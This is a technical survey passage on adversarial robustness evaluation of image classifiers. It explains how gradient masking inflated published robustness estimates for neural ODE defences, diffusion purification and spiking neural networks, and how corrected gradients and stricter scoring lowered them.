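Computing gradients by solving backward from the final state is particularly error-prone for defences that pull nearby states together. Suppose a model has one feature z, follows dz/dt = f(z) = z − z³ until t = 5, and chooses a class from the sign of the result. Positive states move towards +1 and negative ones towards −1. A state that starts at 0.9 ends at about 0.999995. If the solver's final value is too high by 0.00001, solving backward exactly from that value gives a starting state of 1.12 instead of 0.9. The program therefore evaluates ∂f/∂z at the wrong states. In a model with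 many features, such errors change how much each feature contributes to the gradient, which can reverse the gradient's sign for some pixels.

Zhuang and colleagues show that solver error generally prevents the backward path from matching the forward one. *Physics-Informed Neural ODEs with Scale-Aware Residuals for Learning Stiff Biophysical Dynamics* (2025) reports a severe case in a model of a nerve cell's electrical spikes. When trained with a backward-solved adjoint, the model generated no valid spikes after the first cycle. Training worked with an adjoint that interpolated the forward path.

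Even an exact adjoint gives the gradient of the ideal equation's solution, which may differ from that of the solver's output. For dz/dt = −1.5z, the exact solution at t = 1 is 0.22 times the starting value, but a single Euler step gives −0.5 times that value. An attacker using the exact solution's gradient would move the input in the wrong direction, as with an equilibrium model whose solver stops early. A tighter solver tolerance usually reduces this mismatch.

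### Fixed and adaptive steps under attack

Early results suggested that neural ODEs were robust without adversarial training. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Chu, Wei and Zhao, 2020) reported 75.23% accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1. The true accuracy can be at most about 11%. As in the DEEPSEC experiments, this limit lets an attacker turn every image solid grey, and the model must give all those grey images the same label, which is correct for at most one digit class. PGD therefore missed successful attacks on at least 63% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, a single-step attack left accuracy at about 60.7% whether the limit was 8/255 or 20/255, which also suggests that the attack was failing.

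Huang and colleagues designed SONet, a neural ODE with paired weight matrices that keep small disturbances from growing. They also tested SOBlock, an ordinary residual network whose first layer is such an ODE block. The table compares the accuracy (in per cent) of both models with that of an adversarially trained residual network on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8/255.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
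|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| Residual network with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

CW is a gradient attack based on the Carlini–Wagner loss. SPSA estimates gradients by making small random changes to the image and comparing the resulting scores, so it doesn't need gradients from the model. SPSA was much weaker than PGD on the TRADES network but much stronger on SOBlock, which is good evidence that PGD did poorly on SOBlock because the model's gradients were unreliable.

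To find the cause, the team trained larger models with different solvers. ODENet in the next table is a neural ODE without the stabilising weights.

| Model | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler, fixed steps | 94.41 | 0 | 0 |
| SOBlock | Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 92.06 | 0 | 0 |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 |
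| ODENet | Euler, fixed steps | 87.04 | 0 | 0 |
| ODENet | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41 | 42.69 | 13.14 |
| ODENet | Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.54 | 36.19 | 7.75 |

Every model with a fixed-step solver fell to 0% accuracy, including those with the stabilising weights, while every model with an adaptive solver kept some accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes mainly from gradient masking by adaptive solvers, and that a looser tolerance can strengthen the masking.

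The evidence for masking is strong, but the evidence about its cause is weaker and fits the "might" in the paper's title better than the paper's firmer conclusion. The team trained a separate network for each solver, so the weights differ as well as the steps. Changing the tolerance had no consistent effect with two other adaptive solvers. CW also gets its gradients through the adaptive solver, yet it reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0%, so those gradients must still have contained useful information. PGD's cross-entropy loss may have been part of the problem. A cleaner test, which would be a form of BPDA, would keep the same weights, compute gradients with fixed steps, and run the resulting images through the adaptive model.

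### What stability can prove

In a neural ODE, if f changes by at most K times any change in the state, a change to the starting state can grow by a factor of at most e^(KT). Chu and colleagues use a bound of this kind to explain why neural ODEs resist attack, but for K = 10 and T = 1 the factor is about 22,000, which rules out very little. The inequality in their proof holds for any step size, so a residual network whose layers satisfy the same condition also has a finite bound, contrary to their argument that it loses the bound because its step size is 1.

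Huang and colleagues prove a stronger property for their blocks. For any limit on the change in the output, all sufficiently small input changes keep the output within that limit, however long the equation runs. The theorem doesn't establish whether this holds for input changes as large as 8/255. It also assumes a small amount of damping, which Huang and colleagues set to zero in their experiments.

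*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) introduces SODEF, a defence designed to make disturbances disappear altogether. SODEF passes an image through a feature extractor and then a neural ODE. Training encourages the features to lie near Lyapunov-stable equilibrium points, which here means points that the state returns to after a small enough disturbance.

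This argument covers only small changes to the features, but an attacker changes the image, and the feature extractor may magnify that change enough to move the state towards another class's equilibrium. In the z − z³ example, the ODE takes starting states of 0.05 and −0.05 to about 0.99 and −0.99. This separates the two classes almost completely, but the boundary stays at zero, so the attacker needs exactly the same change as without the ODE.

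However, for a state that starts at 0.9, the ODE multiplies the gradient by about 0.00006, so a solver that permits an absolute error of 0.001 could return a gradient with the wrong sign. Stability can therefore make a model harder to attack using gradients from the adjoint method without making it more robust.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an exact bound on the permitted perturbation is hard to derive. They also prove that no continuous f can make almost all features stable equilibria when the features vary continuously.

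### The SODEF re-evaluation

Kang and colleagues added SODEF to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with TRADES. They attacked the classifier with and without SODEF at a perturbation size of 8/255, using the adjoint method to compute gradients through the ODE. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | TRADES alone | TRADES with SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48 | 85.18 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08 | 70.90 |
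| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.70 | 64.15 |
| FAB | 54.18 | 82.92 |
| Square | 59.12 | 62.21 |
| AutoAttack | 53.69 | 57.76 |

SODEF seemed to improve robustness by 4.07 points. But Square Attack, the only one of the four attacks that doesn't use gradients, was the strongest against SODEF, though it had been the weakest against the original classifier.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) avoided the ODE's gradients by making adversarial examples for the TRADES classifier and running them through SODEF. Kang and colleagues had tried a similar transfer with AutoAttack, but AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of their transferred images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead used APGD with three loss functions to raise the loss on every image. On 1,000 images, SODEF kept 52.2% accuracy, compared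 with 53.9% for the TRADES classifier under AutoAttack.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, then ran AutoAttack on SODEF with direct backpropagation instead of the adjoint method, which evaluators also used for diffusion purifiers. Accuracy fell to 49.28%, 4.41 points below the 53.69% for the classifier without SODEF. Both figures are upper estimates of robust accuracy, so they don't strictly prove that SODEF did harm. But AutoAttack is usually close to the best known attack on ordinary adversarially trained networks, so SODEF very probably made the classifier less robust, despite the apparent gain.

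Kang and colleagues had themselves tested SODEF for gradient masking, with mixed results. In one test, PGD left SODEF with 55.59% accuracy, but adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network reduced it to 34%, and they acknowledged that masking might be the reason. In another, attacking SODEF directly worked better than transferring examples, and they concluded that the ODE did not mask gradients. But that test used a simple linear ODE, so it is weak evidence about the nonlinear version.

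The results for longer integration times should be read with the same caution. On CIFAR-100, with an L2 limit of 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.33% at T = 6 to 78.80% at T = 8. The paper attributes this to disturbances having more time to die away. But in the z − z³ example, the same extension shrinks the gradient at 0.9 by a factor of about 55 without changing any decision. Testing with direct backpropagation and transferred adversarial examples would help show whether the gain comes from disturbances dying away or from smaller gradients that hinder the attack.

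### Newer defences and exact gradients

Researchers still base defences on stability. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) cites Huang and colleagues' paper on masking, while *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) describes earlier experiments as showing that neural ODEs are inherently more robust than residual networks.

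*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) proposes training that reduces the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the ODE magnifies a tiny change, divided by the running time. The paper describes it as a local indicator of vulnerability. In the z − z³ example, the exponent is about −1.9 at a starting state of 0.9 and +1 at the class boundary, so a low value at one image does not measure the distance to the boundary.

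Memory is now less of an obstacle to testing such defences properly. Checkpointing saves some states and recomputes the rest, which gives exact gradients for an existing model but takes more computation. In *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs*, McCallum and Foster (2024) developed solvers that reconstruct each state algebraically from the one after it, which gives exact gradients with constant memory, even with adaptive steps. In one experiment, their method was at least 2.5 times faster than checkpointing and used 22 times less memory. The gradients are exact only for a model that runs on the reversible solver, so an evaluator who switches an existing defence to it must still check every adversarial example on the defence with its original solver.

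## Why did estimates for diffusion purification keep falling?

Diffusion purification cleans an image with a diffusion model before passing it to an ordinary classifier. To get the gradient, an attacker has to differentiate through about a hundred denoising steps, and the early methods for this were inaccurate. Most researchers also judged each attacked image by a single run, although the defence is random and can classify the same image differently each time. Better gradients lowered the estimated robust accuracy of DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, from about 70% to between 46% and 48% on CIFAR-10. Counting an attack as successful if the image was misclassified in any of several runs lowered the estimate to below 20%.

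### How the defence works

A diffusion model is a generator that has learned to turn noise into images by removing the noise a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which first mixes the input x with random noise ε:

x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t\* increases. The model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses t\* = 0.1, which takes 100 denoising steps. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, about five times the attacker's limit of 8.

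The noise is meant to hide the attacker's changes while leaving the main content of the image visible. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases, but this doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for any particular image. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean one, but the bound is never smaller than the size of the attacker's original change.

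Diffusion purification is attractive because it works with an existing classifier and needs no adversarial training. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, more than five percentage points above the best networks of the same architecture that were adversarially trained without extra data. The attack took so much computation that they ran it on only 512 images.

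GDMP, another defence from 2022, purifies a CIFAR-10 image four times, with less noise. At each denoising step it also pulls the result towards the original input, a technique called guidance that helps to preserve the content.

### Why the gradient is hard to get

Each denoising step runs a network with tens of layers, so the whole defence amounts to thousands of layers. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) names three obstacles for an attacker: gradients can vanish or explode over such a long chain, ordinary backpropagation needs too much memory, and the random noise changes the gradient each time it is computed. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the randomness in particular raised concerns about gradient masking.

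BPDA avoids the long chain, but it assumes that small changes to the input pass through the cleaning step intact. A purifier is designed to erase small changes, so an attacker needs to know which ones will survive. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this by omitting the purifier's derivative from their own attack, and DiffPure's average accuracy under attack rose by 27 points.

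Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method. The path it reconstructs can differ from the real one, a weakness it also has with neural ODEs.

Checkpointing avoids this problem. It works as follows:

1. Run the purifier forwards and save the image at each step, but discard the network's internal values.
2. Rerun the last step from its saved starting image, this time keeping the internal values.
3. Use those values to convert the gradient at the end of the step into the gradient at its start, then discard them.
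4. Do the same for the step before, and continue back to the attacked image.

For 100 steps on CIFAR-10, the saved images hold about 307,000 numbers, or just over a megabyte. The program holds the internal values of only one step at a time, but it must run each step forward a second time. The gradient is exact only if each rerun repeats the original step exactly. Kang, Song and Li report that checkpointing cut memory use more than tenfold, and say they were the first to use it against diffusion purification.

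Lee and Kim instead used a shortened version of the purifier, which they call a surrogate process. It removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, for example 10 rather than 100, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker computes gradients with the short version and tests the resulting images on the full defence.

### Estimates from a single run

The table shows estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each based on one final purification per attacked image. The 2022 figures are from Nie and colleagues, the 2023 figures from Lee and Kim, and the 2024 figure from *ADBM* by Li, Sun and colleagues (2024). Both 2025 figures appear in *DiffBreak* by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), which was presented at NeurIPS in 2025 and quotes the higher figure from Liu and colleagues.

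| Year | Attack | How it gets the gradient | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | BPDA with EOT | Treats the purifier's derivative as 1 | 81.40 |
| 2022 | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64 |
| 2023 | PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38 |
| 2023 | PGD with EOT | Surrogate process | 46.84 |
| 2024 | PGD with EOT | Checkpointing | 45.83 |
| 2025 | AutoAttack | Checkpointing | 62.11 |
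| 2025 | AutoAttack | Corrected checkpointing | 48.05 |

Lee and Kim's comparison is the clearest evidence that bad gradients inflated the early estimates. When they replaced only the adjoint gradient in the same attack, the estimate fell by 27.5 points. For GDMP, they measured 24.06% with the surrogate process, compared with 75.59% under BPDA.

The single-run estimate has hardly fallen since. Li and colleagues used 200 PGD steps with 20 noise draws at each. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, both well within the variation between repeated tests. The test images and classifiers differ between papers, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little. The 62.11% estimate shows that checkpointing alone does not ensure a strong attack. The use of AutoAttack may explain part of why this estimate is higher, since Lee and Kim found AutoAttack weaker than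 PGD with EOT on these defences. However, Kassis and colleagues also used AutoAttack and got 48.05% with only ten steps.

Better gradients also reduced the apparent benefit of randomness. Nie and colleagues found that a version of DiffPure that adds no noise while denoising had a robust accuracy of 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the standard version. They suggested that randomness made the standard version harder to attack. When Li and colleagues computed the gradients with checkpointing, the gap was much smaller, 41.21% compared with 45.83%. Most of the original 31-point gap was therefore probably an artefact of the adjoint gradients, which worked poorly on the noisy denoising path.

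Li and colleagues also shortened the noise-free version to a single denoising step. It kept 41.41% robust accuracy, even though an attacker can easily differentiate through one step. The length of the chain is therefore unlikely to explain most of the robustness that still appears in single-run tests.

### Faults in the checkpointing code

Kassis and colleagues found several faults in earlier checkpointing programs. One involves the current time, which the network that removes the noise takes as an input. A widely used software library stores that time in a different number format from the checkpointing code. The rounding differences add up over the steps, so the rerun doesn't quite repeat the original. Kassis and colleagues think several earlier attacks had this fault but do not identify them all.

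They measured its effect on one CIFAR-10 image. At DiffPure's setting of t\* = 0.1, the relative error was 100%, which means that the difference between the faulty and correct gradients was as large as the correct gradient. They take this to mean that the two were nearly at right angles, but the size of the error alone doesn't show the angle or how much the faulty gradient weakened the attack. A gradient that points in the correct direction but is twice as long as the correct one also has an error of 100%, and PGD would take the same steps with either.

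Earlier attacks also averaged gradients over too few noise draws, usually 10 to 20, which they computed one after another. Kassis and colleagues found that repeated estimates of the gradient kept getting more consistent up to about 64 draws. Their program purifies up to 128 copies of a CIFAR-10 image at once, which makes it practical to average over more draws.

The most serious fault affects guided defences such as GDMP, which use the input both as the starting point for the noisy image and as a guide at every denoising step. Earlier programs differentiated through only the starting point. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute unless the programmer requests them. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in the gradient calculation, GDMP's single-run accuracy fell to 19.53%.

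MimicDiffusion, a 2024 defence, depends on guidance entirely. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the denoising. A one-number version shows what goes wrong. Let the state z start as noise and move a tenth of the way towards the input x at each step:

z → 0.9z + 0.1x

After 20 steps, raising x by 1 raises z by about 0.88. A program that treats the guidance as a constant omits this dependence and returns a gradient of zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change x.

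The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the guidance gradients and attacked the same type of classifier with AutoAttack, purifying each image 128 times. Robust accuracy fell to 2.73% when a single misclassification among the 128 runs counted as a successful attack, and to 25.78% under a majority vote. Even with majority voting, the original figure was 67 points too high, so most of the drop comes from the restored gradients.

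For the other defences, the contribution of each fault is less clear. Kassis and colleagues measured how each fault distorts the gradient, but report robust accuracy only with all faults corrected.

### One run or many

A randomised defence may classify an attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that all N runs are correct is (1 − p)^N. With a 10% failure rate, this is 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 over ten runs, so the attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

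Worst-of-N accuracy is the share of images that the defence classifies correctly on all N runs. Majority-vote accuracy is the share for which the most common answer among the N runs is correct. The table gives the chance that a single image passes each test, counting a tied vote as a failure.

| Failure rate per run | One run | Worst of 10 | Majority of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | nearly 100% |
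| 10% | 90% | 35% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 85% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 17% |

Voting makes the usual result of a single run more likely, whether that result is right or wrong. It also changes the defence, because the owner has to purify every image N times. In the worst-of-N test, the defence stays the same and the attacker can try again.

Wang and colleagues considered a login system, where an attacker needs one success and the system may block the account after ten failures. Kassis and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to keep trying indefinitely against spam or phishing filters. They call single-run tests of these defences statistically invalid. That is too strong for an average over many images. If 40% of the attacked images are classified correctly in one fresh run, 40% is a fair estimate of how often the defence withstands one attempt. It is little help in estimating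 how often the defence withstands ten attempts, because one run doesn't show whether the same images would be classified correctly every time.

Worst-of-N accuracy under attack should be compared with worst-of-N accuracy on unaltered images, because a random defence makes mistakes on those too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DiffPure classified unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly on 90.98% of runs, but only 76.56% of the images were classified correctly on all ten runs. If every image had the same failure rate, the second figure would have been about 39%, so the mistakes cluster on certain images. Measuring an attack by the fall from 91% to worst-of-ten accuracy therefore overstates its effect by about 14 points.

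### Separating the two causes

Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on DiffPure and GDMP with two kinds of gradient and scored the results both ways. They used 256 CIFAR-10 images and ten purifications for each test.

| Defence | Gradient | Worst of 10 (%) | Majority of 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffPure | Exact | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73 | 53.52 |
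| GDMP | Exact | 7.03 | 16.80 |

Both exact gradients and a stricter scoring rule lowered the estimates. Under majority-vote scoring, attacking with exact gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 33 points. Switching from majority vote to worst-of-ten, still with exact gradients, lowered it by another 22. BPDA looks quite effective under the worst-of-ten rule, even though most runs still classified most of the attacked images correctly.

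Kassis and colleagues also followed Liu and colleagues in purifying each finished adversarial image 20 times and counting the defense as beaten if any of the 20 attempts failed. Liu and colleagues had reported robust accuracy of 56.25% for DiffPure and 40.97% for GDMP. With corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues found 30.86% and 10.55%.

The worst-of-ten figures may underestimate robust accuracy against an attacker who has only ten attempts. The test purifies the image ten times after every attack step, for up to 100 steps, and stops at the first failure, which allows up to 1,000 runs. An image that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs, but would then probably pass the next ten. Selecting lucky draws in this way can also lower the majority-vote figures. An attack on a randomised defence can therefore underestimate robust accuracy unless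 the evaluator retests the saved images with fresh noise.

### Do averaged gradients mislead the attack?

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the high early estimates. EOT works well if one change to the image can fool most purifications. They argue that purifications often have different weaknesses, so the averaged gradient leads to a change that fools few of them.

Suppose that 60% of purification runs are most vulnerable when one colour value rises by 8, and the other 40% when it falls by 8. If the loss in each group drops with the square of the distance from its peak, the average loss peaks at a rise of only 1.6. An attack that raised the value by 8 could fool 60% of the runs, while an attack that maximised the average loss might fool none.

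The DiffHammer attack searches for the largest group of purifications that a single change can fool. At each step, it estimates how likely each sampled purification is to belong to that group and weights that purification's gradient accordingly. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purified images and passes the result back through one representative purification, instead of differentiating through all ten.

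DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.54% averaged over runs and 22.66% in the worst of ten runs. Ordinary PGD with EOT reduced it to 52.73% and 31.05% on the same measures. DiffHammer also got close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps.

Kassis and colleagues reply that faulty gradients caused this gap. They found that the DiffHammer code ran the purifier with small steps but computed gradients as if the steps were larger, using the same saved images, so the gradients matched neither process. They then reran the attacks with corrected gradients. The last row adds Kang, Song and Li's DiffAttack method, which tries to make the image deviate from its normal denoising path at intermediate steps.

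| Attack with exact gradients | DiffPure, worst of 10 | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of 10 | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| DiffHammer | 10.16 | 38.28 | 7.81 | 25.39 |
| DiffAttack | 15.63 | 39.45 | 3.91 | 14.45 |

Standard AutoAttack with corrected gradients did better than the original DiffHammer, which supports the reply. Under majority vote, DiffHammer led by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure and did clearly worse on GDMP. DiffAttack had a small lead on GDMP, but on ImageNet it left DiffPure with 42.21% robust accuracy under majority vote, while the standard attack left it with 32.81%.

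But DiffHammer beat the standard attack by seven points on DiffPure in the worst-of-ten test. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation. Seven points is 18 images, which is more than chance would usually produce in a sample of this size. Concentrating on one group may therefore still help an attacker who needs only one success.

Kassis and colleagues also prove that an attack with accurate averaged gradients changes the purifier's whole distribution of outputs, and they conclude that the purifications do not fall into fixed groups. The proof explains how an attack can turn the purifier against the classifier, but it doesn't rule out the problem Wang and colleagues raised, because in the example above the averaged gradient is perfectly accurate and still leads to +1.6.

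### What remains under majority vote

Diffusion purification retains some robustness against the corrected attacks if it purifies each image several times and takes a vote over the resulting predictions. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, increasing the number of purifications per image from ten to 128 raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 39.45% to 47.72%, and GDMP's from 16.80% to 32.81%. Kassis and colleagues report that the gains level off at around 128 purifications. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight purifications, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 29.69% with one classifier and 32.81% with another.

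These results come from running AutoAttack on 256 images, and a stronger attack may lower them. The 47.72% is close to the 44.04% that Madry's early adversarially trained network scored under AutoAttack, and far below the best entries on RobustBench. Purification also takes about 27 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

Purification can weaken a classifier that is already robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained network improved it. But when Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of a network with 60.0% robust accuracy, the combination had a robust accuracy of at most 51.75% averaged over runs and 35.15% in the worst of ten.

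Voting gives much less protection against attacks outside the usual limits. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that shifts colours smoothly across neighbouring pixels, because the purifier's noise hides isolated changes more easily than broad ones. The attack limits changes by a measure of visible difference instead of capping the change to each colour value. It reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 under a vote of 128, and to 0% on ImageNet under a vote of eight. These results do not refute the 47.72% at 8/255, because the threat model is different.

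## How reliable are robustness estimates for spiking and other recurrent networks?

A spiking neural network computes with brief on-off signals, called spikes, over several time steps. A spike has no useful derivative, so a gradient-based attack needs a smooth substitute, and its success depends heavily on which substitute the evaluator picks. Many published robustness estimates for spiking networks have been much too high for this reason. Researchers have made similar claims of natural robustness for other recurrent networks, which also update an internal state step by step, and these claims have weakened under closer testing.

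### Spikes and backpropagation through time

The most common spiking neuron keeps a running total called the membrane potential, V. At each time step, part of the total leaks away and the neuron adds its new input I:

V ← λV + (1 − λ)I

If V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a 1 to the next layer and resets V to zero. Otherwise it sends a 0. Engineers value these networks because adding ones and zeros takes less energy than multiplying decimals. To classify a still image, the network usually receives the same pixel values at each of four or eight time steps.

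Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the input is a constant 1.5. The potential is 0.75 after the first step and 1.125 after the second, so the neuron fires on the second and fourth steps. Any constant input between 1.34 and 1.99 produces the same two spikes, but an input of 2 produces four. The derivative of the output is therefore zero almost everywhere, as with the rounded colour values described earlier.

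A neuron's potential carries over from one time step to the next, so the gradient has to pass through time as well as through the layers. Backpropagation through time does this by treating each time step as another copy of the network and applying the chain rule across all the copies. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes the two routes by which a spike affects the loss. The spike feeds the next layer at the same step, and it changes the neuron's own potential at the next step. The gradient along both routes includes the derivative of a later spike, so exact derivatives would make the whole gradient zero.

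Programs therefore replace the spike's derivative with a smooth function, the surrogate gradient. An attacker does the same, using real spikes in the forward pass and the surrogate only in the backward pass, which is a form of BPDA. The network doesn't use the surrogate to make predictions, so a trained network need not come with one, and a surrogate that worked well for training may be a poor choice for an attack.

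### Sharp and flat surrogates

A popular surrogate is the slope of an arctangent curve:

g(x) = α / ( 2[1 + (παx/2)²] )

Here x is the distance between the potential and the threshold, and α sets the sharpness. The table gives the surrogate's value at two distances.

| Distance from threshold | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.920 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.010 |

As α grows, the surrogate gets closer to the true derivative of the step, but it also vanishes for every neuron that isn't very near its threshold. If few neurons are that close, the attack has almost no gradient to follow. A small α gives a flatter surrogate, which keeps the gradient from vanishing but gives weight to neurons that no permitted change could switch. Suppose an attacker can move potentials by at most 0.2, so that one neuron at distance 0.1 from its threshold can switch but twenty at distance 1 cannot. With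 α = 2, the twenty together have twice the weight of the one, so they can reverse the sign of the gradient. With α = 20, they have less than a quarter of its weight.

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, measured how much the choice of surrogate affects attack success. They ran APGD with seven surrogates on 1,000 correctly classified images from each CIFAR dataset, leaving the forward pass unchanged. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified after attacks with the best and worst surrogates at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

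| Network | Training | Best surrogate | Worst surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.6 (arctangent) | 17.4 (fast sigmoid) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES with generated images | 56.0 (rectangle) | 34.1 (fast sigmoid) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Friendly adversarial training | 73.2 (sigmoid) | 54.6 (piecewise exponential) |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | HIRE, which adds crafted input noise | 95.9 (piecewise linear) | 26.2 (piecewise exponential) |

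An evaluator using the fast sigmoid would have concluded that an undefended network withstood the attack on more than 80% of the images. Yet on a HIRE network for CIFAR-10, the fast sigmoid was the strongest of the seven surrogates, at 93.6%. The arctangent is a good first choice, but no surrogate was best in every case, and one that fails on one network may reveal that another is vulnerable.

### Attacking with many surrogates

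The obvious remedy is to try many surrogates and count an image as broken if an attack using any of them succeeds. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025) uses 19 ways of computing the gradient: 16 combinations of surrogate shape and settings, and three methods that replace the spiking calculation more drastically. The paper's main defence takes an adversarially trained ordinary network, removes most of its connections, converts it to a spiking network and trains it a little further.

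The next table shows results for a CIFAR-10 network with 90% of its connections removed, under a single-step attack at 8/255. The network's clean accuracy was 89.5%.

| Gradient used by the attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Piecewise linear, width 0.25 | 84.04 |
| Piecewise linear, width 1 (used in training) | 54.81 |
| Piecewise linear, width 3 | 75.65 |
| Best single surrogate (exponential) | 50.40 |
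| All 19, combined image by image | 41.1 |

The first three rows show the trade-off, since the same surrogate shape did badly both when it was very narrow and when it was very wide. The combined attack reduced robust accuracy to 9.3 points below what the best single surrogate achieved, so different surrogates succeeded on different images. Evaluators commonly reuse the training surrogate, which here would have overestimated robust accuracy by almost 14 points, even relative to this weak single-step attack.

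With APGD and the cross-entropy loss, the ensemble reduced robust accuracy to 21.1%, while Square Attack reduced it to 36.3% after 5,000 queries. It is a good sign when a gradient attack beats Square Attack, but that doesn't show that the gradient attack is close to the best possible. Schmolli and colleagues also point out that under Square Attack, the spiking network's robust accuracy was 3.6 points higher than that of its non-spiking counterpart. They consider this the fairer comparison because the attack runs identically on both. But gradient attacks fooled both networks on many more images, so Square Attack's results are weak evidence about which is more robust.

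Their ensemble also beat the rate gradient approximation (RGA), an attack designed for spiking networks that uses neurons' average firing rates. On a spiking network for TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, ten steps of RGA left 15.7% robust accuracy at 4/255. One step of the ensemble left 14.7%, and ten steps left 9.2%.

The use of only ten attack steps remains a weakness. When Schmolli and colleagues checked another of their networks, robust accuracy fell from 27.9% with ten steps to 25.4% with 40. They take the small, steady decline as a sign of reliable gradients, but it also means that their ten-step figures are somewhat too high.

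### A surrogate that adapts during the attack

An ensemble uses the same surrogate for every neuron in each run, although some neurons stay close to their thresholds and others stay far from them. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adjust the surrogate's sharpness separately for each neuron, time step and image. The paper appeared at the major computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026.

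They begin with a measure of how far the gradient has vanished at distance x from the threshold:

G(x) = area under the surrogate between −x and x

The total area is 1, so G ranges from 0 to 1. The true derivative of a step has all its area at the threshold, so G is 1 everywhere else. For the arctangent surrogate with α = 2, G is 0.19 at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold and 0.80 at a distance of 1. With α = 20, they rise to 0.80 and 0.98.

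The evaluator chooses a target A for the average of G, and the attack makes each surrogate as sharp as that target allows. The rule is

α = ω / (M + γD)

where M is a running average of the neuron's distance from its threshold during the attack, D is a running average of how much that distance varies, γ sets the weight of D, and ω depends on A and the surrogate's shape. For A = 0.87 and the arctangent, ω is about 3.07. Leaving D aside, a neuron that usually sits 0.1 from its threshold gets α ≈ 31, and one that sits 1 away gets α ≈ 3.1. At their usual distances, the nearer neuron then has ten times the weight of the farther one.

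The team calls this the adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG). They prove that the rule keeps the average of G at or below A, using the fact that G is concave, so its average over many distances can't exceed its value at the average distance. The proof doesn't show which A produces the strongest attack, so they tried values of A between 0.82 and 0.90 and reported the best result. This is legitimate for an attacker, who may try as many settings as time allows.

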